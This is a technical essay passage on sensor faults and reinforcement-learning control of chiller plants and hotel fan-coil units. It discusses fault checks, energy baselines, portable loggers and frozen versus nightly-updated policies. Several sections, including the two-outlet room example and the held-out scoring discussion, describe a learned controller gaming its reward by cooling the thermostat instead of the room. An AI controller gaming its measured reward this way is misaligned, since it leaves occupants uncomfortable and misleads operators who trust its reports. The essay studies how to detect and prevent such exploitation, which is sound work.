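Luo and colleagues found both kinds of fault in the records of their first plant, along with missing data, sudden jumps, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Mismatched units can disable a limit without anyone noticing. If a sensor reports in Celsius and someone has entered its 45°F limit as 45, the water could warm to 45°C (113°F) before breaking the limit. A range test would catch this particular mistake, because a normal reading of 7 would be below freezing in Fahrenheit.

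The team repaired some of the faulty data by recalculating values or inferring them from other variables, and dropped the rest from the training set. It then made a checklist of the problems, which sped up the same work at the second plant. During live control, the software could fill a short gap in a sensor's data with a recent measurement. This kept the controller running, but with an old value until the gap ended.

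Neither test can detect a modest error. A reading of 43°F for chilled water that is really at 45°F is well within any sensible range. The false level reading at Texas City would probably have passed both tests, since it stayed plausible and kept changing.

### The hotel forecaster's five gates

The hotel system has a more elaborate set of checks, but they protect its forecaster, not the controller that chooses valve positions. The forecaster is a separate neural network that predicts each unit's temperature five minutes ahead and learns from every new reading, so a bad reading is also a bad training example. Ali and colleagues put five gates between the readings and the network:

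- The missing-reading gate fills a gap with the unit's usual value for that time of day.
- The range gate moves an implausible temperature to the nearest plausible limit. It limits other readings by their distance from the average.
- The tensor gate replaces anything that is not a finite number with zero.
- The learning gate blocks an update if the calculated error is not finite, and caps the size of every other update.
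- The lifecycle gate can reject a whole cycle of data. It also protects the saved model against interrupted writes and mismatched software.

To fill gaps, the system keeps a running average for each of the 288 five-minute slots in a day. Yesterday's reading counts for half of the average, the previous day's for a quarter, and so on. Filled-in values never enter the average.

Because updates are capped, one corrupt reading can change each of the network's parameters only slightly, however large the error. The team replayed eighteen months of hotel data through the deployed software and examined three one-cycle spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C. The forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles, or 45 minutes at most.

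This protection does not prevent the network from learning a lasting error. The forecaster is trained to predict the next reading, so if a thermometer reads 2°C low for a month, training moves the network towards the wrong value in thousands of small steps. Its average error of 0.1 to 0.4°C is also measured against sensor readings rather than true room temperatures. The system reports the error of each previous forecast as a sign of how far to trust the next one. That error would jump if a sensor suddenly failed, but it would hardly change during a slow drift.

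The valve controller receives the readings separately and does not yet use the forecasts to choose a valve position, so an accurate forecast does not protect it from a faulty thermometer.

### Duplicate sensors

Two thermometers in the same pipe can reveal an error but not which thermometer is wrong, as Luo and colleagues' plant showed. With a third, the controller can use the middle reading. For example, if the three read 45.0, 45.2 and 47.0°F, it would use 45.2°F. A single faulty thermometer can't push the middle reading outside the range of the other two.

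Voting fails if two of the thermometers share an error, for example because a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference.

Duplicate sensors also have to sit close together, or a disagreement may not indicate a fault. Two thermostats side by side under a vent would agree even if the rest of the room were at a different temperature. If an engineer moved one to a desk, the pair would cover more of the room, but a 2°C difference between them might then be normal.

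### Energy and mass balances

A balance uses physics to compare instruments that measure different things. The rate at which chilled water carries heat out of a building is

Q = m · c · (T_return − T_supply)

where m is the flow of water and c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by 1°C, about 4.19 kJ. Suppose a plant cools 50 kg of water per second by 5°C, from 12 to 7°C. It removes about 1,050 kW. If the supply thermometer reads 1.1°C (2°F) low, the water appears to cool by 6.1°C and the calculated load rises to about 1,280 kW. The error is 230 kW, or 22%.

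The condenser loop provides an independent estimate of the cooling load, because it carries away the building's heat plus the heat from the compressor's electricity. If the condenser water carries 1,250 kW and the compressor draws 200 kW, the building must account for 1,050 kW. That does not match a calculated load of 1,280 kW, so at least one instrument is wrong.

The balance cannot detect every error, because the other instruments are imperfect too. Suppose the condenser flow is 60 kg/s, and each loop's flow meter is accurate to 5% and its temperature difference to 0.3°C. If these errors are independent, the two estimates could easily differ by about 130 kW in a plant with no faults. A discrepancy of 230 kW would stand out, but the 105 kW discrepancy caused by a thermometer that is off by 0.5°C would not.

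Engineers can narrow down the cause by checking how the discrepancy changes with load. A thermometer that is 1.1°C off still causes a discrepancy of 230 kW at half load, when the flow is the same and the water cools by 2.5°C. A flow meter that reads 22% high causes a discrepancy of 230 kW at full load but only 115 kW at half load. Engineers cannot tell from the balance whether the supply thermometer reads low or the return thermometer reads high.

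If a plant has two supply thermometers that disagree, engineers can calculate the load with each and check which result agrees with the condenser-side measurements. Luo and colleagues do not report such a calculation. They suggest, as future work, building physical relationships between measurements into the networks, but their purpose is to help the networks learn from less data.

A mass balance applies the same reasoning to flows. If three chillers receive 20, 15 and 15 kg/s, the common pipe should carry 50 kg/s. Where liquid can accumulate, the change in level should match the difference between inflow and outflow. This comparison could have exposed the false level reading at Texas City.

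### Statistical models of normal operation

Many relationships between readings are too complicated to write down as a balance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds them in past data. Engineers first collect readings from normal operation, and the analysis identifies a few patterns that explain most of the way the readings vary together. It then tries to reproduce each new set of readings as a mixture of those patterns. What it fails to reproduce is the residual:

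e = x − P Pᵀ x

Here x is the list of readings, each minus its usual average, and the columns of P are the patterns. A large residual means the readings no longer relate to one another in the usual way.

Suppose two thermometers normally rise and fall by equal amounts, which gives a single pattern. If only one reads 2°C above average, the closest match to that pattern puts both at 1°C above, leaving residuals of +1 and −1°C. If both read 2°C above average, the pattern matches them exactly and leaves no residual, even if the rise comes from an error that shifted both equally.

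Xu and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Shengwei Wang and Jingtan Cui that used PCA to detect and diagnose sensor faults in chillers. The method can relate dozens of readings at once, so it is more powerful than comparing pairs of readings. But it treats past data as normal. If a sensor was already 2°F off when engineers collected the data, the error becomes part of the sensor's usual average. A new controller can also cause false alarms by running healthy equipment under conditions missing from the past data, such as the colder condenser water BCOOLER used.

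### A controller that replaces suspect readings

Xu and colleagues designed an RL controller to keep working when its sensors are faulty. It has three neural networks:

- The predictor estimates the current indoor temperature from 20 earlier time steps of data, including temperatures and airflow.
- The selector chooses between this estimate and the sensor's actual reading.
- The controller uses the chosen temperature to set the airflow every 15 minutes. Its reward penalises energy cost and temperatures outside 20 to 24.4°C.

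The team trained the selector to pick whichever of two temperatures was closer to the true value. The predictor learned from eight days of simulated operation with occasional faults added. This assumes that a new building's sensors work for at least the first few days. In a separate test without faults, pre-training the predictor on a simple physical model of the building cut the data it needed by about three-quarters.

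The evidence comes entirely from a building simulator run with August weather for Riverside, California. In one set of tests, the team gave every reading a fixed chance of being faulty and replaced each faulty reading with a random number between 10 and 40°C. The table gives the share of time that the temperature was outside the comfort range, averaged over the zones, and the energy cost in the study's own units.

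| | Ordinary RL controller | Fault-tolerant controller |
|---|---|---|
| One zone, no faults | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One zone, 80% chance of a fault | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| Four zones, no faults | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four zones, 80% chance of a fault | 34.4% | 5.9% |
| Energy cost, four zones, no faults | 258 | 258 |
| Energy cost, four zones, 80% chance of a fault | 185 | 317 |

The fault-tolerant controller kept the rooms much more comfortable than the ordinary controller did, although in the worst four-zone case its energy cost was 23% higher than without faults. In the same case, the ordinary controller's energy cost fell by 28%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the energy bill, but its rooms were outside the comfort range about a third of the time.

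The faults in these tests were mostly large and brief. If a room is at 22°C, a random reading between 10°C and 40°C is wrong by nearly 8°C on average. The protection weakened when faults lasted longer. In the one-zone building, the fault-tolerant design reduced comfort violations by 79% when each fault lasted one time step, but by only 50% when it lasted five.

Sensor drift can last for months. If all the recent readings are 1.1°C low, the predictor's estimate will probably be low as well, and the selector will be choosing between two temperatures that agree but are both wrong. Xu and colleagues did not test drift or a constant bias.

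### Correct readings from the wrong place

Fault detection finds wrong readings but misses accurate ones taken in an unrepresentative spot, such as beside a cooling vent. A thermostat there gives plausible readings that keep changing, and a reference thermometer next to it would show the same temperature. The energy flows in the chilled water would also balance, because that calculation doesn't use the thermostat's readings. In the reading equation, fault detection looks for a calibration error, b, but the vent's influence is part of h, the effect of the sensor's position.

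A heat balance on the whole room might reveal the problem in principle. In the earlier invented example, the thermostat read 24°C while the room was at 28.3°C and the outdoor air at 35°C, so about 39% less heat would come through the walls than the reading implied. But engineers would need to know how readily the walls let heat through. If they had estimated that from the same thermostat's past readings, the sensor error could skew the estimate and hide part of the discrepancy.

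A PCA model might detect that the thermostat and supply-air readings no longer varied together as they had under the old controller. That change alone would not show that a sensor was broken. A technician who investigated would find an accurate thermostat and might then retrain the model to accept the new pattern as normal.

### Estimating the temperature where people sit

The most direct remedy is to measure the temperature in more places, but sensors at every desk are expensive and get in the way. Two research groups have instead estimated the temperature across a room from a few sensors at its edges.

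Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort*, first mapped a furnished test flat in Seoul. They put temperature sensors at 198 grid points, 1.2 m above the floor, and recorded 50 one-hour heating runs. From 42 of the runs they extracted five spatial patterns, in much the same way as PCA does. Any temperature map of the room is then approximately

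T = T_ref + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + c₅φ₅

where T_ref is a reference map, each φ is a pattern and each c is its strength. In normal use, the system has only 12 sensors around the edges of the room. It finds the five strengths that best match those 12 readings and uses them to calculate the temperature at all the other points.

On the remaining eight runs, the average error was about 0.6%, and the worst map was less than 1°C off. In later tests, people moved around and opened doors. The team checked those estimates against physical thermometers at only three points in the room, and the average error rose to 2.13%, or 0.56°C.

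The maps show differences within a room that a single reading can miss. After 15 minutes of heating with a setpoint of 26°C, predicted comfort varied across the room by 1.26 points on a seven-point scale from cold to hot. In one experiment, two people with the same clothing and activity level had predicted scores 0.68 points apart because they were in different places.

*A sensor-driven physics-informed neural network for real-time occupant-centric space heating control* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates temperatures in a laboratory kitchen with an electric heater, using only four sensors at the room's edges. The researchers trained it on real measurements and on a detailed simulation of the room, with a penalty for breaking a simplified law of heat flow. In ten simulated cases, its estimates differed from the simulation's temperatures at 108 points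 by 0.13 to 0.24°C on average, and the error at any time step stayed below 1.85%.

Those errors are relative to the simulation, which differed from real thermocouples at 12 positions by an average of between 0.09 and 0.19°C. The two errors could add up to about 0.4°C, so the accuracy may not be much better than in Seoul.

The network is fast enough for live control. A three-hour simulated test took about a minute, compared with almost nine hours using the detailed simulation. In that test, the network kept the temperature near a moving person at about 22 to 23°C. Its estimates differed from the detailed simulation by 0.67% on average and by 2.46% at worst, or about half a degree, which is half the width of the target range.

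### When a reconstructed temperature is misleading

A reconstruction is reliable only if the room behaves roughly as it did during training. Suppose that, in all the training runs, a desk was half a degree warmer than the nearest wall sensor. The controller then learns to send cold air along the wall, so the sensor reads 22°C while the desk is at 25°C. A method that relied on the old relationship would estimate the desk's temperature as 22.5°C.

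The Seoul method has some protection against this. It fits five unknown strengths to 12 readings, so an unfamiliar airflow may produce readings that no mixture of the patterns can match. Engineers could treat a poor fit as a warning, but they would get no warning if the new readings happened to resemble a familiar pattern.

Bai and colleagues' simplified heat-flow law includes conduction but leaves out air movement, which is difficult to measure in a room. The model therefore has to learn any effect of moving air from its training data. This worked in a kitchen with an electric heater, but a room with a strong vent would need its own training examples.

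Neither group used a learning controller. Kim and colleagues calculated each setpoint from the estimated comfort of the people in the room, and Bai and colleagues used simple on-off control. If an RL controller were rewarded based on a reconstructed temperature, it could learn to exploit errors in the estimate, as it could with a wear model. A reconstruction also needs ordinary fault checks, since one bad sensor out of four could distort the whole map. Bai and colleagues leave sensor failures to future work.

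### How many sensors a controller needs

The number of sensors a controller needs to perform well can differ from the number people need to check it. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, simulated air flowing past a cylinder in two dimensions. An RL controller used pressure sensors in the cylinder's wake to reduce drag by blowing or sucking air through two small jets on the cylinder.

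Two earlier studies of similar problems had used 151 and 236 measurement points. With 12, the controller reduced drag by 18.4%. The team then looked for sensors to remove:

1. They trained a controller with all 12 sensors and stopped changing it.
2. They gave a second controller an adjustable gate for each sensor. An open gate passed on the reading, and a closed gate replaced it with a stored value.
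3. They trained the second controller to copy the first, with a penalty for open gates and for sensors whose readings were strongly correlated.

This process left five sensors, with which the controller performed about as well as the best earlier ones. Paris and colleagues point out that fewer sensors also mean less hardware and fewer ways for the system to fail.

However, the process removes sensors whose readings largely duplicate those of others, and fault detection relies on that duplication. If two thermometers always agree, a controller can manage with one, but nobody can then tell when that one drifts.

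The cylinder study could safely remove sensors because its reward did not depend on them. The simulator calculated the drag from the forces on the cylinder, so a poor choice of sensors would have lowered the reward. In a building, the same thermometers often supply both the controller's inputs and its reward. Removing the thermometer at the desk could then make the measured comfort look better.

The 12-sensor controller also coped with random noise several times stronger than the signal. That does not show how it would handle a constant error, which would not average out over time.

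### An energy baseline outside the controller's reach

Operators can also judge a controller by a measurement that is not part of its reward or its inputs. The extra sensors at the outlets of Kazmi and colleagues' hot-water tanks provided such a measurement.

Ali and colleagues make it a design principle to verify results with "an instrument the system cannot touch". For energy, they use a baseline, a model of how much energy a hotel would have used on a given day under its ordinary control. The saving is

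S = Ê − E

where Ê is the baseline's estimate and E is the metered energy. The team fits the model only to days when the ordinary building management system was in charge, so the learned controller's behaviour cannot influence the estimate.

The model is a linear regression on nine variables, most of them describing the weather. The most important variable is how far the day's average outdoor temperature is above 20.25°C, the point at which the hotel's need for cooling starts to rise. The team compared 295 versions of six kinds of model. The linear model tied for first with a more complex one, and the team chose the linear model because it is easier to interpret.

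The baseline's accuracy varied a good deal between test periods:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 46 days of ordinary control, total energy | Error of 0.07% |
| Ordinary control 7 to 11 months after training, typical daily error | 8.6% to 13.1% |
| 43-day validation period, average bias | 7.85%, outside the team's limit of 5% |

The error in the total was only 0.07%, partly because daily errors cancelled out. The failed test is more worrying, because a bias of 7.85% is nearly as large as the 9% that BCOOLER saved on the university campus. Depending on its direction, such a bias could hide most of a real saving or make an ineffective controller appear to save energy. Ali and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the building, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity.

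When the team retrained the baseline model on more data, covering 607 days of ordinary control, its error in total energy over another test period fell from 6.05% to 1.38%. The share of day-to-day variation it explained in that period rose from almost none to about 40%.

The team has not yet used the baseline to evaluate a learned valve controller. It tested the baseline at a 545-room hotel, but the controller is running in shadow mode at a different hotel. The planned pilot would also give only a rough estimate at first. After the four weeks that the team estimates it needs to measure a 10% saving, it could say with 68% confidence only that the true saving was between about 5% and 15%.

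The baseline also depends on the hotel's main heat meter. Heat meters generally calculate heat from the water's flow and temperature difference, so they are prone to the same thermometer errors as the balance in the chiller plant. If one of the meter's thermometers drifts after the team has fitted the baseline, the drift could look like a saving.

Most importantly, the baseline checks energy and not comfort, so shutting every cooling valve in the hotel would count as an enormous saving.

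### Occupant surveys

A survey measures comfort without relying on a temperature sensor, but it takes up people's time. Every two minutes, Kim and colleagues asked four volunteers how warm and how satisfied they felt, making about 960 requests over 12 runs of 40 minutes. Few office workers or hotel guests would tolerate being asked that often.

Asking people to respond only when they are uncomfortable, as Mulayim and colleagues did, takes much less effort. But people who don't respond may be comfortable, or they may have stopped bothering to respond.

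Occasional surveys of many people fall between these extremes. Suppose 10% of guests are dissatisfied under ordinary control and 20% under a learned controller. By a standard calculation, a hotel would need about 200 independent answers under each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one guest in ten replies, it would have to survey roughly 2,000 guests under each. Detecting smaller differences takes far more answers, for example nearly 4,000 under each controller for a rise from 10% to 12%.

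### Portable loggers and inspections

Portable temperature loggers are battery-powered instruments that record the temperature wherever someone leaves them. They are especially useful in a trial that alternates two controllers, because operators can compare temperatures at the same spot under both.

In a made-up example, the thermostat averages 24.0°C under both an ordinary controller and a learned one. A logger on the desk averages 24.5°C on days of ordinary control and 25.8°C on days of learned control. The gap between desk and thermostat is 0.5°C under ordinary control and 1.8°C under learned control, so the learned controller appears to have added 1.3°C to the gap. If the logger reads 0.4°C too high, both gaps are 0.4°C too large, but their difference is still 1.3°C.

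This comparison helps separate exploitation from ordinary sensor error. If a badly placed thermostat affects both controllers equally, it adds the same amount to both gaps, and the error cancels out. Operators would still have to compare days with similar weather and occupancy, since those also affect the gap.

Most of the cost is labour. If a technician needs 15 minutes to place each logger and another 15 to collect it and download the data, 20 loggers take ten hours per round. One round may not be enough, since the gap can vary with the season. Occupants also have to agree to the loggers and leave them where they are.

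A logger can stop being an independent check even if the controller never receives its data. If engineers adjust the reward after each round until the loggers show good results, they are selecting a controller partly for the temperature at those spots, and the rest of the room may be no better. Moving the loggers between rounds makes this less likely.

Inspections can find problems that may never show up in temperature data. A technician can check whether a valve really moves when the controller commands it to, clean a blocked filter, or calibrate a sensor against a reference instrument. Inspections require travel and working time, and examining the inside of a chiller means taking it out of service.

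A technician in the room can also see within seconds that a thermostat is beside a vent or behind a cabinet. But if inspections happen only once or twice a year, a controller that changes its behaviour between visits could run unchecked for months.

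## Frozen and continually updated controllers compared

A frozen controller has the same policy on the day after an inspection as on the day before. One that retrains every night may have a different policy by the next morning, so a clean inspection says less about how it will behave. The controllers in the earlier cases learned at different times:

| Controller | When it learned | Moved real equipment |
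|---|---|---|
| Roomba and evolved circuit | During the experiment, on the hardware | Yes |
| BCOOLER | Daily, from the plant's data | Yes |
| House in Indiana | Beforehand from past records, then daily | Yes |
| Factory heating network | Beforehand, in simulation | Yes |
| Hotel valves, version 7E | Beforehand, in a simulator built from logs | No, shadow mode |
| Hotel valves, second version | Nightly, from recorded data | No, shadow mode |

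### What freezing prevents

Freezing a controller does not remove an exploit that it learned before installation. If a simulator places the thermostat in a stream of cold air, a policy trained in it can learn to cool the thermostat rather than the room, and it will do the same in any real room with a similar layout. Logs from a real plant can also contain gaps between sensor readings and true conditions, if the old controller created them.

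A frozen controller can also follow a drifting sensor, as an ordinary thermostat would, but it cannot try new actions in the real plant and keep the ones that score better.

### How repeated updates can build an exploit

In the invented room with two cold-air outlets, when a share *a* of the air is sent past the thermostat, the thermostat reads 24 − 3*a* °C and the temperature at the desk is 24 + 2*a* °C. The reward is highest at a reading of 22°C. Suppose the controller starts with *a* = 0 and tries slightly different shares during the day. Each night, an update moves the policy's value of *a* by up to 0.1 towards the shares that earned more reward.

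| Nights since installation | Share of air past thermostat | Reading | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0°C | 24.0°C |
| 1 | 0.1 | 23.7°C | 24.2°C |
| 4 | 0.4 | 22.8°C | 24.8°C |
| 7 | 0.67 | 22.0°C | 25.3°C |

Each action shifts the reading and raises the reward, so the next update makes that action more likely. A frozen controller installed with a = 0 would have left both temperatures at 24°C.

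BCOOLER ran a similar cycle on real equipment. Luo and colleagues describe it as a form of policy iteration, in which the software re-evaluates the current policy with data up to the latest day and then improves it. BCOOLER made 288 decisions on a full day of control, and at the 5% exploration rate about 14 of them were exploratory. It controlled a plant for about 45 days of a three-month trial, which would amount to about 650 exploratory decisions.

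BCOOLER favoured settings that might save energy, so its exploration was most likely to find a measurement gap if using it appeared to save energy. Whether or not the 47°F setpoint exploited an error, it shows that a policy can pick up sensor peculiarities from plant data. A simulator with perfect thermometers would not have contained the 2°F disagreement.

The hotel's second version cannot yet complete this cycle. Ali and colleagues record the command the equipment carried out, which in shadow mode comes from the ordinary feedback loop, so the nightly learner never trains on the effects of its own commands. A month without problems in shadow mode would be weak evidence about what it will learn once it controls the valves.

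The hotel design also uses the same network weights for every unit. The policy uses each unit's recent history to tailor its commands, but an update based on one badly placed thermostat could still affect rooms whose thermostats are well placed.

### Retraining schedules

In their comparison of earlier systems, Ali and colleagues list BCOOLER's deployed policy as "frozen" and its online learning as "periodic". Both labels can be correct if the networks stayed fixed while the controller was running and a retrained version replaced them at intervals. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER daily, so it was not frozen in the stricter sense of never changing after installation.

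The hotel's second version is labelled "nightly", but it updates no more often than BCOOLER. A clearer difference is that the hotel's learner runs on a small computer in the building, whereas Ali and colleagues describe BCOOLER as updated from the cloud.

Updating a controller more often lets it respond sooner to changes in the plant, but leaves people less time to examine each new policy. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues updated the controller every two hours on the first day so that it would adapt faster, then once a day.

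BCOOLER retrained on all the data collected so far, so after a month one new day made up only about 3% of it. Keeping old data makes one day of misleading data less harmful, but it can also slow the controller's response to a repair.

Suppose a chiller's thermometer reads 2°F above the master sensor for 60 days, and then a technician corrects it. A week later, a model that learned only the average difference would still predict a gap of about 1.8°F. A model that received recent readings from both thermometers could adjust sooner.

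### Why operators want updates

A policy that suits a plant at installation may not suit it a year later. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger immediately makes a chiller more efficient, and recalibrating a thermometer changes its readings at once. During BCOOLER's live trials, engineers several times changed the software that turned its decisions into equipment commands. After changes like these, a frozen controller would keep using relationships that no longer held.

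Recalibration could turn BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint from harmless to harmful. If the policy were frozen, the plant's fixed rules or an engineer would have to compensate. Retraining could correct the setpoint automatically, but only if the new readings were accurate.

Ali and colleagues say they retired the first hotel controller partly because it could not adapt and its simulator had faults. Moving it to a new site would also have required another training run on specialised hardware. The second version uses recorded data, which avoid the simulator's errors but still contain sensor errors.

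Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, showed on real equipment how much harm a simulator's assumptions can do. They trained controllers in simulation and ran them at FLEXLAB, a test facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the temperature and flow of the air supplied to a single-zone building and how fast a battery charged or discharged.

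The simulation assumed that equipment would always meet its setpoints, but the real battery often did not. Over 24 hours, energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery as with an idealised battery model under the same controller. Electricity in the test cost $0.13 per kWh most of the time and $1.33 from 4 to 9 pm, so a battery's failure to deliver during those hours would have been especially expensive.

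The comparison lasted one day, and the fault was in how the battery responded to commands rather than in a sensor. An updating controller might have learned to compensate for this, but Prakash and colleagues did not test that. They recommend making the training simulation more realistic.

The abstract also warns about assumptions on sensor placement, but none of the three experiments tests placement. The other two experiments compared controllers in shadow mode. Changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, shifted the air-temperature setpoints by an average of 4.3°C. Training on less accurate data for a fan that used about 8.5% of the building's power shifted them by 3.9°C. Retraining can therefore alter a controller's behaviour substantially even if the building has not changed.

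### Parameter drift in adaptive control

Control engineers studied self-adjusting controllers long before the current work on RL in buildings. An adaptive controller changes its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly it responds to an error, while it runs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) found that several leading designs could become unstable after a long period of apparently normal operation. The evidence came from mathematical analysis and simulation, not from working plants.

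In one simulation, the controller had to hold an output at zero while a constant disturbance of 3 was added to the signal it received. This is mathematically the same as a sensor reading 3 units too high. The output stayed settled for a long time, but a gain kept growing until the system became unstable.

The gain grew because of the rule that adjusted it. With a target of zero, that rule increases the gain's size at a rate proportional to the square of the reading. A square is never negative, so the gain keeps growing unless the reading is exactly zero. If the gain K changes slowly, the simulated system settles at

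reading = 3 / (1 + 2K)

and the true output is the reading minus 3.

| Gain | Reading | True output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, at the start | 1.30 | −1.70 |
| 5 | 0.27 | −2.73 |
| 17 | 0.09 | −2.91 |

As the gain grows, the reading approaches its target while the true output moves further from it. The system becomes unstable just above a gain of 17 because the controller's design left out some of the plant's faster behaviour.

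A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance would quadruple the time. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that this slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. In the simulated example, a controller frozen at its initial gain would have held the wrong output but remained stable.

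Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were unsuitable for practical use. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) treats their counterexample as one of several failures that researchers have since explained and learned to avoid.

Too little variation in the controller's data can cause such failures. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that sufficient variation, called persistent excitation, plays a major role. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several well-known algorithms could produce bursts of erratic behaviour that later died down.

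*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, describes a later remedy that keeps the adjustable parameters within set bounds. The guarantee applies to a class of plants whose internal states can be measured, so it does not solve the problem of misleading sensors. In the simulated example, capping the gain at 10 would prevent the instability but leave the true output at −2.86.

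### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The findings on drift suggest that engineers should monitor changes in an updating policy as well as the plant's readings. Steady readings do not show that the policy has stopped changing or that it is safe.

Varied data matter in RL too. BCOOLER's exploration added some variation to its data, but the controller in the Indiana house did not explore deliberately and also learned from biased data.

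The runaway gain is less likely to occur in a controller like BCOOLER. Rohrs and colleagues studied controllers that continuously adjusted their own fast feedback. BCOOLER retrained in batches and left the fast feedback to conventional controllers. It chose setpoints within fixed ranges, such as 40 to 52°F for a chiller's water temperature. Such a controller could still drift towards a harmful policy as it updates, without the plant becoming unstable.

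### Keeping a new policy close to the old one

Anderson also discusses the idea that a model of a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a controller change that looks good in the model can make the real plant unstable. This is a reason to keep each new policy close to the deployed one, because the plant's data already cover the deployed policy's effects.

In the hotel, the nightly learner starts at 2 am and makes up to 10,000 small updates in about 45 minutes. It uses a mix of the latest day's data and older records. The learner is penalised for departing from 7E's valve positions, so 7E is its reference policy, or anchor.

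How far the policy can eventually move depends on which earlier policy the limit is measured from. In the two-outlet room, updates of at most 0.1 a night produced the whole exploit in a week because each night's limit was measured from the previous night's policy. If the limit had been measured from the original policy, the share would have stopped at 0.1 and the desk would have reached only 24.2°C.

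Anchoring to 7E discourages this gradual accumulation. One of Ali and colleagues' criteria for the first four weeks is that the median difference from 7E's valve positions should be no more than 5 percentage points. Because this limit applies only to the median, almost half of the commands could still differ by much more.

However, if 7E already contains an exploit or a mistake, a tight anchor to it preserves the fault and slows any correction.

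### Scoring on held-out days

After each night's training, an evaluator scores the hotel's candidate policy on Sundays that the learner has not used. This can reveal a policy that fits the quirks of its training data but works poorly on other days, though not an error that was also present on those Sundays, such as a thermometer that had read 2°C low for months.

The evaluator uses four kinds of score:

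- how far the candidate's valve positions are from those of the ordinary building management system
- how closely the critic's estimates of future reward matched the reward that followed
- an estimate of the candidate's own future reward, which the team treats only as a rough indication
- how often the candidate's larger departures from the deployed policy are in the physically sensible direction

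None of these scores includes an independent measurement of comfort. If the thermometer reads low, the critic can predict the measured reward accurately even though the room is too warm. Closing the valve would also look sensible because the room appears cold.

Recorded Sundays are also limited to what happened under the controller running at the time. If that controller never diverted cold air towards the thermostat, the records cannot show how a candidate that did so would affect conditions at the desk.

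BCOOLER used a different check before deploying a new model. Luo and colleagues assembled a few dozen known relationships between actions and their effects, then tested whether the model had learned them. In one test, they raised and lowered the chiller setpoint by 0.5°F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. The average error across all these tests became the main factor in the deployment decision.

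These tests caught models that ignored the controller's actions, a flaw that ordinary prediction scores did not reveal. But a chiller uses less energy when it supplies warmer water, whether or not the master sensor is accurate. A model that correctly learned this relationship could pass the tests while its policy supplied water too warm.

An exploit raises the measured reward by definition, so a gate that approves policies for raising that reward will tend to approve exploits, even when it tests them on days the learner has never seen. To reject them, the gate needs a measurement that the reward does not use, such as one from a logger at the desk. But if that logger helped choose a policy every night, it would soon stop being an independent check, and operators would need other loggers for occasional audits.

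### Rolling back an update

The hotel system can restore an earlier policy by copying a file. This is useful when an update causes an obvious fault, but a person or an automatic check must first notice the problem.

Restoring the previous night's policy may also do little if the exploit developed gradually. In the two-outlet room, going back one night from the final policy lowers the share from 0.67 to 0.6, and the desk cools only from 25.3 to 25.2°C. Operators would have to go back a week to remove the exploit.

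Even then, the learner could rebuild it from the recorded data, which still link cold air at the thermostat to higher reward. Operators would also need to move the thermostat, change the reward, or stop the updates.

### An experiment to isolate continued learning

None of the building trials compared a frozen controller with an otherwise identical one that kept learning, so nobody can credit the growth in BCOOLER's savings to retraining alone.

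A suitable experiment would install copies of one trained policy in many similar rooms and randomly assign each room to keep the original policy or receive nightly updates. Researchers would place some thermostats well and others beside a cooling vent, so that each kind of controller ran with each kind of placement. Without known gaps between thermostat readings and room temperature, finding no harm could mean only that the controllers had nothing to exploit.

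The frozen and continually updated controllers would need the same reward, limits and exploration rate. The frozen controllers would also need to explore, but without learning from the results. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of trying unusual actions for the effect of learning. The two groups could not share network weights, and the researchers would need to repeat the training with several random seeds.

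Loggers at the desks, with their data kept away from both the learner and its update gates, would measure how much the gap between desk and thermostat grew. The following results are invented:

| Average growth in the gap | Well-placed thermostat | Thermostat beside vent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.1°C | 0.2°C |
| Nightly updates | 0.2°C | 1.4°C |

Here, updates add 0.1°C to the gap with a well-placed thermostat and 1.2°C with one beside a vent. The difference, 1.1°C, is an estimate of the extra widening caused by the poor placement. To show exploitation, the researchers would also need to find that the measured reward rose while conditions at the desks did not improve.

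The experiment should last long enough to include sensor recalibration and a change of season, when updates are most likely to help. It could then measure both the benefit of adapting to a changed plant and the harm from learning to exploit the errors of a faulty sensor. A hotel with hundreds of similar fan-coil units would be a practical site, provided that guests could override the controller in their rooms.
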